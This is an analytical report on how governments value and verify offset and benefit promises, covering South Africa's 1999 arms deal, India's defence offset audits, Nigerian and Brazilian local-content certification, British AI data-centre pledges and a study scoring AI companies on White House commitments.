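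Indonesia and the United States signed their full agreement on 19 February 2026. The next day the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The administration immediately turned to other tariff laws, so Indonesia could not assume that the pressure had gone. Indonesia's exemption of American companies from its local content rules takes legal effect only once both countries complete their approval procedures. If it does, Indonesia could still impose such rules on a Chinese or Korean phone maker, but not on the American companies that develop many of the leading AI models.

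## How promised benefits are counted

After a supplier signs an offset contract, officials have to assign a value to its factories, training courses and purchases and credit that value against its obligation. A government that values them generously can forgive most of what the supplier owes without changing the amount in the contract.

### The credit formula

For a single project, the usual calculation is:

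**offset credit = money invested × multiplier + sales attributed to the project**

The money invested is what the supplier itself puts in, and the multiplier applies only to that amount. Attributed sales are the revenue, from local customers or exports, that officials accept the project generated.

The credit ratio is total credits divided by the money invested. The aircraft maker in the earlier example spent $350 million and earned $500 million of credit, so its ratio was about 1.4.

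A high ratio of credits to supplier spending can arise without cheating. Suppose a supplier puts $10 million into a new factory, the government applies no multiplier, and the factory sells $10 million of goods a year for ten years. The credits total $110 million, so the ratio is 11. If the factory would not exist without the supplier, the credits reflect real production, though they overstate the country's gain because part of each sale pays for imported materials. A ratio in the dozens or hundreds is harder to explain this way and gives officials reason to check the individual projects.

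Neither half of the formula accounts for additionality. To measure it, an official has to estimate what sales, jobs or investment would have been without the promise and count only the amount above that. If a factory employed 200 people before the deal and 250 after it, the supplier can claim at most 50 jobs, and fewer if the factory was already growing.

### South Africa's 1999 arms deal

In December 1999, South Africa bought fighter and trainer jets from BAE Systems and Saab, light helicopters from Agusta, and corvettes and submarines from two German consortia. The full cost by 2020 was $6 billion to $7 billion, according to recent estimates. Critics asked why a country with mass unemployment, five years after the end of apartheid, needed submarines. The government pointed to the offsets and said the deal would bring more than 100 billion rand (about $10 billion) of economic activity and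 65,000 jobs.

Offsets also helped decide who won. Officials gave equal weight to technical quality, loan terms and offsets, and several winners relied on large offset promises although their equipment was neither the most suitable nor the best value. Advisers had told the government that some of the promised projects, including two steel mills central to two bids, were not viable. A finance ministry team had also modelled the purchase and found that if suppliers did not substantially deliver, the country would lose 138,000 jobs and annual growth would fall by 0.1 to 0.4 percent between 2001 and 2008.

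The accounts became public through a commission of inquiry under Judge Willie Seriti. It reported in 2016 that suppliers had substantially met their offset obligations, but the High Court set the report aside in 2019 because the commission had made no attempt to investigate the deal. Trade department officials had testified and handed over documents to the commission, and Holden (2020), in *Offsets in practice*, used these to compare the credits with the money spent. Paul Holden is a long-standing critic of the deal who saw the papers because the commission had called him as a witness, but his totals come from the department's own files.

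The December 1999 contracts gave suppliers a dollar of credit for each dollar they invested. The negotiators insisted on this rule because they believed "the targets would require little effort to be achieved" without it. Very soon after the contracts were signed, the trade minister, Alec Erwin, abandoned the rule, arguing that suppliers would otherwise recover their costs through hidden charges. The obligations kept their dollar values, but suppliers no longer had to spend a dollar to earn a dollar of credit.

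The department then began offering "package deals". A company that invested in a project the department considered strategic received a large multiplier and got its credits at the start. The credits were irrevocable, so the company kept them even if the project collapsed. By the time of the inquiry, officials could testify that every major contractor had materially met its obligation. The table gives Holden's figures, with ratios calculated from the unrounded amounts.

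| Contractor | Money invested | Investment credits | Sales credits | Total credits | Credit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE and Saab (jets) | $225m | $2,012m | $4,859m | $6,872m | 30 |
| Thales (corvette combat systems) | $140m | $199m | $591m | $791m | 6 |
| Agusta (helicopters) | $71m | $185m | $619m | $804m | 11 |
| Dollar total | $436m | $2,396m | $6,070m | $8,466m | 19 |
| German Frigate Consortium | €44m | €517m | €1,545m | €2,062m | 46 |
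| German Submarine Consortium | €60m | €961m | €2,156m | €3,118m | 52 |
| Euro total | €104m | €1,478m | €3,702m | €5,180m | 50 |

Under the one-to-one rule, the suppliers would have had to invest about $2.89 billion and €960 million. Holden calculates that they invested 15 percent of the dollar sum and 10 percent of the euro sum. However, he lists the frigate consortium's obligation in dollars and its investment in euros, while the department recorded both in dollars. With both in dollars, the shares are 17 percent for the dollar contracts and 6 percent for the submarines.

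The department also recorded more spending than Holden does by the suppliers of the jets ($399 million) and the submarines (€70 million). On its figures, the jet suppliers made 23 percent of their promised investment and the submarine suppliers 7 percent, and the ratio for the jets falls from 30 to 19. On either set of figures, more than three-quarters of the promised investment was not made.

### An aircraft-parts maker and a swimming pool

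Denel Aerostructures, a state-owned maker of aircraft parts, had lost money for years. The trade department encouraged Saab to become a part-owner and use its expertise to return Denel to profit. A package deal gave Saab $1.5 billion of credits at the start, $600 million for investment and $900 million for local sales, and the department later added $204 million for further sales. The project covered almost a quarter of what BAE and Saab owed. According to Holden, Saab invested $6.6 million in the project.

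Holden's totals of $1,704 million in credits and $6.6 million in investment give a credit ratio of 258, but he reports 192. He may have combined figures from two documents, since the department recorded Saab's investment as $8.87 million, and dividing the credits by that amount gives 192. Even at the lower ratio, Saab earned $192 of credit for each dollar it spent.

The partners cancelled the management agreement after three years, and the company's profitability had not changed. Outside auditors concluded that Saab had not delivered the turnaround it was supposed to achieve. Saab kept the credits because they were irrevocable.

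The second project was in Port Elizabeth, a seaside resort. Saab spent about $1.4 million restoring a heated swimming pool, the MacArthur Baths, and hired a marketing company to advertise South Africa to Swedes. The department credited the pool at its cost, with no multiplier. It credited the advertising with $627 million of export sales, because tourists spend foreign money.

The department reached the $627 million by taking the increase in Scandinavian visitors up to 2011 and assuming that each stayed 17 days and spent $150 a day, or $2,550 in all. At that rate, that is about 246,000 extra visitors. The department accepted Saab's claim that its campaign, which ran only in Sweden from 2002 to 2003, had caused the whole increase, even though South Africa hosted the football World Cup in 2010. Nobody checked whether the visitors had seen the advertisements or gone near Port Elizabeth.

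The credit ratio is about 425, based on the department's figure of $1.48 million for the pool. The true ratio must be lower, because that figure excludes Saab's spending on advertising, which the company never disclosed. If Saab spent $5 million on advertising, the ratio would be 97.

Officials could have tested Saab's claim by comparing the rise in Swedish visitors with the rise in visitors from the Netherlands or Germany, where Saab ran no campaign. If Dutch arrivals had risen by 60 percent and Swedish arrivals by 65 percent (invented figures), officials might have credited the campaign with only the five-point difference.

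### Where the extra credit came from

The dollar credits in Holden's figures consist of $436 million that suppliers spent, $1.96 billion that officials added to the value of that spending, and $6.07 billion for sales. Sales made up 72 percent of the total. Multipliers can account for at most 23 percent of it, so abolishing them would have left most of the gap between credit and spending.

Attribution was the larger problem. When several investors paid for a project, the department often credited the supplier with the whole investment, arguing that the project would not have happened without the supplier's share. Erwin explained that the department wanted as much investment as possible and had no real interest in who supplied it. Crediting the whole investment is reasonable if the supplier's money was decisive, but if two foreign suppliers each put $5 million into a $50 million plant and each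 claims its money was decisive, the government records $100 million of investment.

Credit could far exceed investment. BAE and Saab put $3.4 million into a plant making ferrochrome, an alloy used in stainless steel, and received $987.5 million of credit, a ratio of 294. The department attributed 6,000 new jobs to the project. Since $3.4 million is about $560 a job, other investors must have paid for nearly all of the plant. The department also gave BAE and Saab $302 million of credit for exports of ABB electrical equipment, although it recorded no investment by them in that project and no new jobs.

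Baselines were often missing. In 2012 the department's internal auditors examined 40 of the deal's 121 offset projects. Corruption Watch, a South African anti-corruption group, reports that some contracts did not list job creation as a requirement, and that the department had no figures for employment at the start. The auditors therefore could not tell new jobs from old ones. Alfreds, writing for the same group, reports that in 24 projects that had promised 56,531 jobs, the auditors found 3,815, or just under 7 percent, and could not verify even those.

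The department recorded 13,690 new jobs, including those from a related order for naval helicopters. It also recorded 13,190 jobs "saved" or "retained", which require no growth, and 27,380 indirect jobs. For every project the indirect figure is exactly twice the number of new jobs, so officials must have applied a standard factor instead of counting the jobs. The three groups total 54,260 jobs, or 83 percent of the promised 65,000, while new jobs alone make up 21 percent of the promise.

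### The case for multipliers, and a test

Multipliers have a sound purpose, which is to offset a supplier's preference for the projects that earn credit most cheaply. Suppose a supplier can buy $100 million of local furniture and resell it abroad at a loss of $5 million. Earning the same credit by training engineers would cost the full $100 million, because the supplier cannot resell the training. The government would need to apply a multiplier of 20 to training to make the two cost the same.

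At that rate, however, a $100 million obligation buys only $5 million of training. A multiplier gets the country a more useful benefit but less of it, so a government that plans to use one should set a larger obligation. South Africa instead set its obligations on the assumption that each dollar of credit would represent a dollar of actual benefit, and introduced multipliers afterwards. The finance ministry had also assumed this in its modelling.

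The South African multipliers led arms suppliers to invest in struggling tea estates, abalone farms and a microchip maker, projects they would hardly have looked for on their own. But an investigation into Ferrostaal, a member of the submarine consortium, reported that the company picked projects for the credits they would earn rather than for their commercial prospects. The submarine suppliers also put €7.5 million into the film of Nelson Mandela's autobiography and earned 40 times that amount, €300 million, in credit.

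Thales gave $4 million to Evertrade, a new company that planned to treat medical waste with radio waves, and Thales received $171 million in irrevocable credits in advance. The credits were worth about 43 times the investment, or roughly 150 times if the investment was just over $1.1 million, the auditors' 2012 figure. Evertrade had stopped operating by the end of 2004, after authorities found used needles and amputated limbs in plastic bags outside its premises.

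Holden identifies seven failed projects, including Denel and Evertrade, that earned just under $3 billion in credits, or 35 percent of all the dollar credits. A policy that steers companies towards risk is likely to produce some failures, so these alone do not refute the case for multipliers. The worse mistake was to give failed projects the same credit as successful ones. If the department had released Saab's credits only as Denel's losses shrank, Saab would have had a reason to make the turnaround work.

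Thales also made a large investment without a multiplier. It provided $80 million of credit to the Industrial Development Corporation, a state-owned development bank, for lending to small businesses. This was more than half of everything Thales invested and twelve times Holden's figure for Saab's investment in Denel. Thales may have expected repayment, so the sum may overstate what the company gave up. Still, Thales put substantial money into a useful purpose at one-to-one scoring, which weakens the department's argument that it had to offer such generous terms.

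### Counting AI promises

Few AI promises have a credit formula, but companies and governments publish numbers for them, and similar errors can creep in.

Free subscriptions are easy to overvalue because they have a list price. In a hypothetical deal, a developer gives 500,000 citizens a subscription that normally costs $20 a month and values the gift at $120 million a year. Suppose 150,000 people use it, of whom 20,000 were already paying for it. Those 20,000 save $4.8 million a year. The other 130,000 had not bought it at $20, and if it is worth $8 a month to them on average, they gain about $12.5 million a year. The total benefit is then roughly $17 million a year, or 14 percent of the developer's figure.

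The $8 is a guess. Some people who could not afford the subscription may value it at far more than $20, which is a reason to give it to them first. A government can replace some of the guesswork with data by asking the developer how many recipients had a paid account before and how many are still active after six months.

Counts of "people trained" depend on what a person must do to qualify. Microsoft's goal of giving 20 million Indians AI skills by 2030 could refer to people who enrol in a course, finish it, or can do something new at work a year later. If a million people enrol, 300,000 finish and 100,000 pass a test, a company can truthfully report any of the three numbers as people trained. Someone who takes three short courses may also be counted three times, and many office workers will learn to use AI without any programme.

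Counting the money spent on training does not solve this. Siemens owed South Africa offsets on an order from Eskom, the state electricity company, and spent 25.7 million rand on two institutes that trained boilermakers and fitters. The department multiplied that amount by 25 and granted 643.5 million rand of credit, more than half of Siemens's obligation. The credit depended on spending, so a badly taught course would have earned as much as a good one. Counting the people who can do the work without supervision is harder, but it measures what the country wanted.

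### Announced and built in Britain

Headline investment totals are the AI promises that most resemble offset credits. A company names a sum, and a government adds it to others and cites the total in speeches as if the money had already been spent. Britain has the best evidence so far on what happens after these announcements, because journalists visited the sites.

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, as part of a £31 billion package of technology investment. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) summarises the Guardian's later findings. The partners had promised up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in north-east England by early 2026, rising to 31,000. Nobody had applied for planning permission or started building at Cobalt Park, the only site they had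 named.

The original wording promised very little. According to the trade publication Computer Weekly, Nscale said that OpenAI would "explore offtake of up to 8,000" chips, and OpenAI could keep that promise without renting any. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended the project in April 2026 and said it would go ahead once regulation and energy costs allowed.

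Other British projects have run into similar trouble:

| Project | Announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 chips by early 2026, then 31,000 | Paused in April 2026 with no construction at the named site |
| Nscale supercomputer, Loughton | 23,040 chips running by early 2027 | A working scaffolding yard in March 2026; years of delay over grid power |
| AI Pathfinder | A £15 billion project | Ended after the company had raised just over £100 million |
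| Nscale with BT and Nvidia | Up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites | Going ahead |

Cawley (2026) reports the grid problem at Loughton in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, and Hunt (2026) describes the end of AI Pathfinder in *Michael Dell, Lord Johnson and the ‘gun to the head’ meeting*. AI Pathfinder had raised less than 1 percent of its headline sum. The only project in the table that is going ahead is the smallest, and it uses buildings BT already had.

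The British government did not check the £14 billion of private commitments in its AI action plan of January 2025. The Next Web reports that the figure relied on the companies' own claims. A government press release described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed. The technology department told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". South African officials at least recorded what suppliers had spent, so anyone can now calculate the ratios.

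Delayed investments may still be made, and a government has some reason to publicise plans that may attract other investors. Spending is also rising. The construction data firm Barbour ABI, cited in Reuters' *UK data centre spend to soar to £10 billion a year* (2025), put spending on new British data centres at £1.75 billion in 2024 and forecast £2.38 billion for 2025 and £10 billion a year by 2029. At the rate forecast for 2025, the £31 billion package would take about 13 years to spend, though it covered more than data centres and Barbour ABI's figures may leave out much of the cost of chips.

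Figures for the national pipeline of projects need similar caution. The government does not publish its data on individual sites, so Alexander (2026) compiled her own dataset for *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*. She found about 2 gigawatts of data centres in operation and nearly 20 gigawatts planned or announced. Only 5.3 gigawatts of the planned capacity came from companies that already run data centres. Much of the rest came from property and infrastructure firms, some of which still need a buyer or a tenant. She also found that much of the existing capacity sits unused, so a finished data centre may not yet benefit anyone who needs computing power.

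Official statistics cannot show how much companies have built. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, says it cannot separate investment in data centres from other investment. For example, it records a property company's data centre under real estate. It also has no source of data on companies' expected capital spending. In a companion article, the ONS estimates digital infrastructure investment at £11.2 billion in 2025, compared with £3.6 billion under its existing definition. The larger number comes from reclassifying investment that was already in the accounts. Under the broader definition, investment fell by 4 percent from 2024, so comparing the new figure with an old one would wrongly suggest a large increase.

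Even when a promised project goes ahead, it can be unclear which company's promise should get the credit. Nscale's campus at Narvik in Norway began as Stargate Norway, with OpenAI as the intended customer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI never concluded an agreement and that Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there, on top of its earlier $6.2 billion commitment to the site. If Norway had kept a ledger of AI promises, it might have counted the campus twice, once for OpenAI and once for Microsoft. The quick replacement also suggests that cheap power and a ready site drew the investment, and that OpenAI's promise added little.

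Job totals need the same scrutiny. *Data centres* (Clark, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, reports that a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland should create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. Construction will employ more people for a few years. In *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026), the Cabinet Office promises that a Scottish site will "support" more than 3,400 jobs. That word can cover builders, suppliers' staff and people who already had work, as South Africa's retained and indirect jobs did.

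Even an accurate count of jobs leaves out what the country gave up to get them. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, argues that finance ministries should ask what the same money would produce in its next-best use. Britain gives up electricity as well as money, because data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. If the connection for a data centre with 400 workers could have gone to a factory with 1,000, the government should count a loss of 600 jobs, and then decide whether the computing power is worth it.

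## How delivery is checked

Officials apply a multiplier to an amount of money, and the supplier that owes the benefit usually reports that amount. Somebody therefore has to check that the factory order, training course or investment took place as claimed. India has an unusually full public record of these checks, because its national auditor, two parliamentary committees and the defence ministry have all produced figures on largely the same contracts.

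### From a claim to a public figure

Suppose an aircraft maker owes India offsets and buys $10 million of machined brackets from a workshop in Bengaluru. It files a claim with the defence ministry and attaches the purchase order, the invoice, the shipping bill (the exporter's customs declaration) and the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods). An official checks that the documents match and that the offset rules allow this product and this workshop. If so, the ministry grants the credit. It later reports the total credits across all its contracts to parliament.

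Each step can fail separately. The supplier may have lost the papers or claimed credit for something the rules exclude. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found five contracts in which suppliers counted Rs 3,410 crore (about 34 billion rupees) of equipment as investment, although the rules at the time did not accept equipment (CAG 2012). The ministry may leave the file unopened for years, and the public total may combine claims that officials have accepted with claims they have not yet read.

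Even when every step works, the documents prove only that a transaction happened. A bill of lading for the brackets is not evidence of additionality or capability transfer.

### India's 2020 audit

India introduced offsets in 2005. For most of the period that the CAG examined, a foreign supplier with an arms contract above Rs 300 crore had to put at least 30 percent of the contract's value back into India's defence and aerospace industry. It could buy from Indian firms, invest in them or give them technology. The CAG presented its audit of the policy to parliament on 23 September 2020. Foreign suppliers had signed 46 offset contracts by March 2018, worth Rs 66,427 crore (Mathew 2020, *Defence offset policy performance dismal*), or about $9 billion (Grevatt, *Indian MoD urged to review offset implementation*).

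Most of this was not yet due, so the auditors compared what suppliers should have delivered by December 2018 with what they had claimed and what the ministry had accepted.

| Stage | Rs crore | Share of amount due |
|---|---|---|
| Due by December 2018 | 19,223 | 100% |
| Claimed by suppliers | 11,396 | 59% |
| Accepted by the ministry | 5,457 | 28% |

Press reports gave the accepted amount as 48 percent, which is its share of the claims. It was 28 percent of what suppliers owed.

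The auditors also examined Rs 2,711 crore of claims from 17 contracts. The ministry had accepted Rs 410 crore, or 15 percent, and had rejected the rest for defects such as missing shipping bills and bills of lading. A company that exports aircraft parts should be able to produce a shipping bill. A missing one does not prove that the supplier bought nothing, but without it the ministry has no independent evidence that the goods left the country.

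The ministry caused some of the shortfall. NewsClick's *CAG Report on Defence Offsets Policy Reveals Failures on All Fronts*, an opinion article that cites the audit paragraph by paragraph, reports that Boeing had claimed 90 percent of its offsets on the contract for P-8I maritime patrol aircraft, while officials had verified 6 percent. The true rate of delivery across the 46 contracts was probably between 28 and 59 percent, but neither parliament nor the auditors could say where in that range.

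Suppliers had been meeting about Rs 1,300 crore of their obligations a year, according to NewsClick, and would have needed to meet about Rs 9,170 crore a year to finish by 2024. Nineteen contracts worth Rs 15,508 crore should already have been complete. Suppliers claimed to have completed ten of them, which together were worth only 19 percent of that sum.

The auditors found that direct purchases from Indian firms made up 90 percent of the value of the offsets. Foreign investment made up 3.5 percent, and by 2018 suppliers had claimed none of it. The auditors found no case in which a foreign supplier had transferred high technology to Indian industry. The closest was when Russia's state arms exporter transferred equipment for making artillery guns to India's state ordnance factories.

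Purchases suit suppliers, who need the parts anyway, and inspectors, who can check customs papers. Technology transfer offers neither advantage. A rule that credits only what officials can document will therefore push suppliers further towards purchases, unless the government also decides in advance how it will recognise a successful transfer.

### The Rafale engine

India's purchase of 36 Rafale fighters from France, for about Rs 59,000 crore, carried an offset obligation of 50 percent. Scroll.in's *Rafale deal* describes what India's national auditor, the CAG, reported about one part of it. In September 2015 Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, and the missile maker MBDA offered to meet 30 percent of their obligation by giving high technology to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency. DRDO did not list the six technologies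 it wanted until April 2016. The companies refused five of them, saying most were outside their core competence.

DRDO then asked for help with Kaveri, an engine India had been trying to develop for its own light combat aircraft. In October 2019 the defence ministry told the auditors that the supplier had not yet been able to confirm the transfer. That same month Dassault handed over the first Rafale.

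Safran, which makes the Rafale's engine, was the obvious teacher for an engine project, since Dassault builds airframes and MBDA builds missiles. ThePrint's *CAG report flags vendors’ ‘dilly-dallying’ on offsets deals, cites Rafale as example* reports that Safran said in 2020 that it remained committed to the transfer and had reopened talks with DRDO after a dispute over price. The CAG cited the case as an example of suppliers that make offset promises to win a contract and are not "earnest about fulfilling these commitments". The two sides also disagreed about what the offer of "high technology" covered. The engine transfer was still unconfirmed three years after India signed the deal in September 2016.

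The auditors could not record a default either. According to NewsClick, the Rafale offsets ran to 2023, with most of the value in the last two years. An inspector in the third year of such a schedule can report only that nothing has happened yet. If the contract had required the two sides to agree on a list of technologies by the end of the first year, the auditors would have had a deadline to check.

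### Ninety-four percent claimed, 45 percent unfulfilled

On 22 July 2026 parliament's Public Accounts Committee (PAC), which follows up the CAG's audits, presented its own report on offsets. The committee found that about 45 percent of offset obligations remained unfulfilled on 18 December 2025, according to *Management of Defence Offsets* (Toppo 2026), a summary for the Indian think tank PRS Legislative Research. It attributed this mainly to projects that suppliers had planned when they signed but that never materialised.

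The ministry told the same committee that suppliers had claimed 94.3 percent of the obligations that had fallen due, a much better figure. South Asian Herald's *India Plans Technology-Driven Defense Offset Overhaul* reports that suppliers had claimed $9.45 billion of the $10.02 billion due, on 56 contracts with total obligations of $13.215 billion.

Both percentages can be right because they measure different things. The ministry's figure leaves out obligations not yet due and counts a claim as soon as the supplier files it. The committee's figure seems to cover all obligations up to 2033. Another parliamentary body, the Standing Committee on Defence, published the ministry's figures for 7 January 2026, which make it possible to break down the 45 percent.

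| Part of the $13.2 billion | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that officials had decided | $7.24 billion | 55% |
| Claims awaiting a decision | $1.97 billion | 15% |
| Due, but not claimed | $0.81 billion | 6% |
| Not yet due | $3.20 billion | 24% |

The last three rows add up to 45 percent, which is probably how the committee reached its number. If so, more than half of the "unfulfilled" share was work that suppliers did not yet have to do, and a third was waiting for officials to act. Suppliers had failed to file claims for only about 6 percent of the total.

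The first row is less reassuring than it looks because it may include rejected claims, which don't reduce a supplier's obligation. The Wire's *PAC's Retrospective Examination of Defence Offsets Seems Odd* (2026), by Amit Cowshish, a former financial adviser on arms purchases at the ministry, says that officials had "either accepted or rejected" these claims. If they had rejected a tenth of the $7.24 billion, the share of obligations that suppliers had discharged would fall from 55 to 49 percent. In March 2022, auditors had accepted $2.9 billion of the $4.59 billion that suppliers had claimed, or 63 percent, and were still examining the rest, according to LatestLY's *Par Panel Asks Def Ministry to Be Cautious*.

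India also lets a supplier ask for "re-phasing", which moves the deadline for part of an obligation to a later year. Each approval reduces the amount due now, so the percentage claimed rises without any further delivery. The ministry's total for claims fell from $9.45 billion in December 2025 to $9.21 billion on 7 January 2026, which should not happen to a running total unless someone has withdrawn or corrected claims.

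Cowshish reads the record as evidence of slow paperwork, not widespread default. He is right that suppliers sped up, as their claims grew from about $1.5 billion at the end of 2018 to more than $9 billion seven years later, much faster than the pace that had worried the CAG. But he is counting claims, and the CAG's main complaint was about what suppliers had chosen to deliver. The PAC found little change in what they delivered. It still considered technology the weakest part of the programme, and seven technology transfer proposals were under examination.

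### What the ministry and the suppliers say

The ministry blames part of the delay on a rule, since dropped, that made suppliers name their Indian partners and products in their bids, years before the work began. By the time the work was due, a partner might have closed or a product might have gone out of production, and the supplier had to ask for a change to the contract. Early versions of the procedure had no way to handle such requests. Suppliers may now provide these details after signing, either a year before the work or when they claim the credit.

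This will remove a lot of correspondence. It also means that at signature the government may have only a sum of money and a list of eligible categories to check delivery against. When a supplier first names its partner in the claim, an official cannot tell that the original plan has collapsed.

India's defence ministry told parliament's Public Accounts Committee that suppliers preferred buying goods to transferring technology, and that many of the technologies they offered to the Defence Research and Development Organisation were unsuitable or already available in India. It had similarly told the Comptroller and Auditor General that suppliers chose the projects. NewsClick responded that the ministry's own procedure gave them that choice.

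Shephard Media's *Foreign firms want India to simplify cumbersome offset policy* reports suppliers' complaints about years of unsettled obligations, too few eligible Indian products to buy and a policy that kept changing. The suppliers wanted a body with the power to settle disputes over old contracts. India has amended its offset guidelines six times since 2005, and the CAG agreed that the repeated changes had created uncertainty. So the suppliers were responsible for the missing shipping bills, but the years of waiting and the changing rules were largely the government's fault.

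The PAC's recommendations mostly concern what the benefits should consist of. It wanted to cap direct purchases and require suppliers to meet at least half of each obligation through foreign investment or technology transfer. It would also extend offsets to all capital purchases, at a lower rate than 30 percent, and drop products that can now sell without help. It found that the existing multipliers, which run from 0.5 for components to 4 for critical technology given to DRDO, had yet to produce significant outcomes. The committee proposed a single multiplier of 2 for key areas and none elsewhere. A supplier that gives DRDO critical technology worth $10 million would then earn $20 million of credit instead of $40 million. This would bring credits closer to the technology's actual value, but it would also make technology transfer less attractive to suppliers that already avoid it.

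The PAC's most relevant recommendation for checking is to involve either the defence accounts department or the ministry's offset office while officials are still drafting the contract. Staff who routinely check claims would presumably ask early on what document will prove that a transfer has taken place. The committee also proposed deadlines for processing and stronger remedies than the current penalty of 5 percent of the shortfall.

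Cowshish doubts that any of this will matter, arguing that manufacturers were never likely to give up their most sensitive designs to satisfy an offset clause. India has signed no new offset contract in five years, and the draft procurement procedure that the ministry released in February 2026 has no offset guidelines. The ministry had told the PAC that it planned to keep offsets for aircraft maintenance and advanced technology, so its intentions are unclear. Whatever happens to the policy, 26 existing contracts are still running, the last until 2033, and someone will have to verify them.

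India publishes more than most arms buyers, but nobody outside government can match a named company's promise with what it delivered. In August 2022, according to Business Standard, the junior defence minister, Ajay Bhatt, said that 15 companies had missed their first deadline but declined to say more because the details were "strategic and sensitive in nature". When the CAG presented its audit in 2020, NewsClick could not find the full text on the auditor's website or on parliament's.

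### Certifying local content in Nigeria and Brazil

A 2010 law in Nigeria created a specialised state body, the Nigerian Content Development and Monitoring Board, to do the checking. The board must approve an oil company's plan for using Nigerian goods, services and workers before a project goes ahead, and it issues a certificate of authorisation to show that the plan meets the law. It checks delivery later by assessing the performance report that each operator must file every year.

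The board condenses these reports into one national percentage. It put Nigerian content at 54 percent for 2023 and 56 percent for 2024, and its target is 70 percent by 2027. The figure is meant to measure how much of the industry's activity stays in the Nigerian economy, but the law sets separate minimums for different kinds of work. It measures engineering in hours worked, steel in tonnes and many services in money spent. Combining these units requires choosing weights, so an outsider who sees only the national percentage cannot tell what total the 56 percent refers to.

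The percentage also depends on how officials treat firms that import and resell, like the pipe reseller described earlier. Suppose an operator pays $100 million to a Nigerian-owned contractor, which spends $70 million of it on pipe from China. If officials go by the contractor's nationality, Nigerian content is 100 percent. If they go by where the money ends up, it is at most 30 percent. The law defines Nigerian content in terms of value added in the Nigerian economy, which points to the lower number, but the operator has an incentive to report the higher one. India's experience suggests that inspection can greatly reduce a reported figure. Suppliers there had claimed 59 percent of what was due in 2018, and the ministry had accepted 28 percent.

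The Nigerian board also has a conflict of interest that India's CAG does not. It is responsible for both raising and measuring Nigerian content, so a rising percentage is evidence of its own success. The 56 percent figure may be accurate, but it needs an outside audit of project invoices, like the CAG's audit of 17 contracts, before anyone relies on it as a measure of delivery.

Brazil's petroleum regulator, the ANP, separated the two jobs. Since rules it issued in 2007, independent companies that it accredits have certified the local content of equipment and services for oil projects. They use a formula:

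**local content (%) = 100 × (1 − value of imported parts ÷ selling price)**

The selling price excludes certain taxes. A valve that sells for 1 million reais and contains 350,000 reais of imported parts has 65 percent local content. The same formula would give the Nigerian contractor's pipe 30 percent, regardless of who owned the contractor. Oil companies use certificates to support their local content claims to the ANP, which can audit the certifiers.

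This method requires tracing the origin of parts through several layers of suppliers, which is expensive for small firms. Certifiers also get their business from the industry they certify. And because the formula measures where value arose rather than skill, a Brazilian factory could assemble the same valve at 65 percent local content for twenty years without learning to design one.

### Scoring AI companies on their White House commitments

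AI promises have been checked much less than this, but one group of researchers has tried to check them systematically. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. Most of the commitments concern safety, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and labelling AI-generated images. The eighth is closer to benefit sharing, since it includes training for students and workers, and work on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

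*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored one point for each question if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked about, and zero otherwise.

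The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple had the lowest, 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. No company scored a point for helping citizens understand AI's capabilities and limits. The whole commitment with the worst result was protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average there as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies had full marks. Even if each had scored two of the three points, the average would be 20.8 percent.

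The scores measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to conduct. A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it did the work and published nothing, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. A point can overstate what a company did, because it rests on the company's own account. The researchers had no independent record to check that account against, whereas in India suppliers' invoices could be compared with customs records.

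Some points were also easy to earn. Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92.2 percent, largely because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for having nothing to label. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9 percent. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on information sharing, since all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues say they credited any constructive step when a commitment was too vague to show what would be enough.

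The vagueness affected the scoring. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, an agreement rate of 75.6 percent, after reading the same kinds of document. A company and a government that later argued over such a promise would have no better basis for settling the dispute.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, fit each signatory's business, and come with public reports, for instance six months after signing. They also recommend that the reports address additionality, meaning whether a company did more than it would have done without the commitment. Their own scores do not measure this. For example, every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, which any company selling a model would do without a promise.

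### Can anyone check the New Delhi pledges?

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AI companies pledged to publish usage data and test models in more languages, but the pledges came without an auditor or a scoring rubric. It is much easier to see whether a company has published some usage data than to check whether the data are right, because the only complete record of what people ask a model is on the developer's own servers. An Indian official who doubts a claim about brackets can ask the customs service, but a Kenyan official who reads that a fifth of AI use in Kenya is for schoolwork has no such office to ask. A household survey could still show whether the figure is plausible.

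Additionality is doubtful as well. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Either company could meet a pledge to publish anonymised data by continuing what it already did. To show a change, an assessor would have to compare publications from before and after February 2026, looking for new countries, finer detail or more frequent releases.

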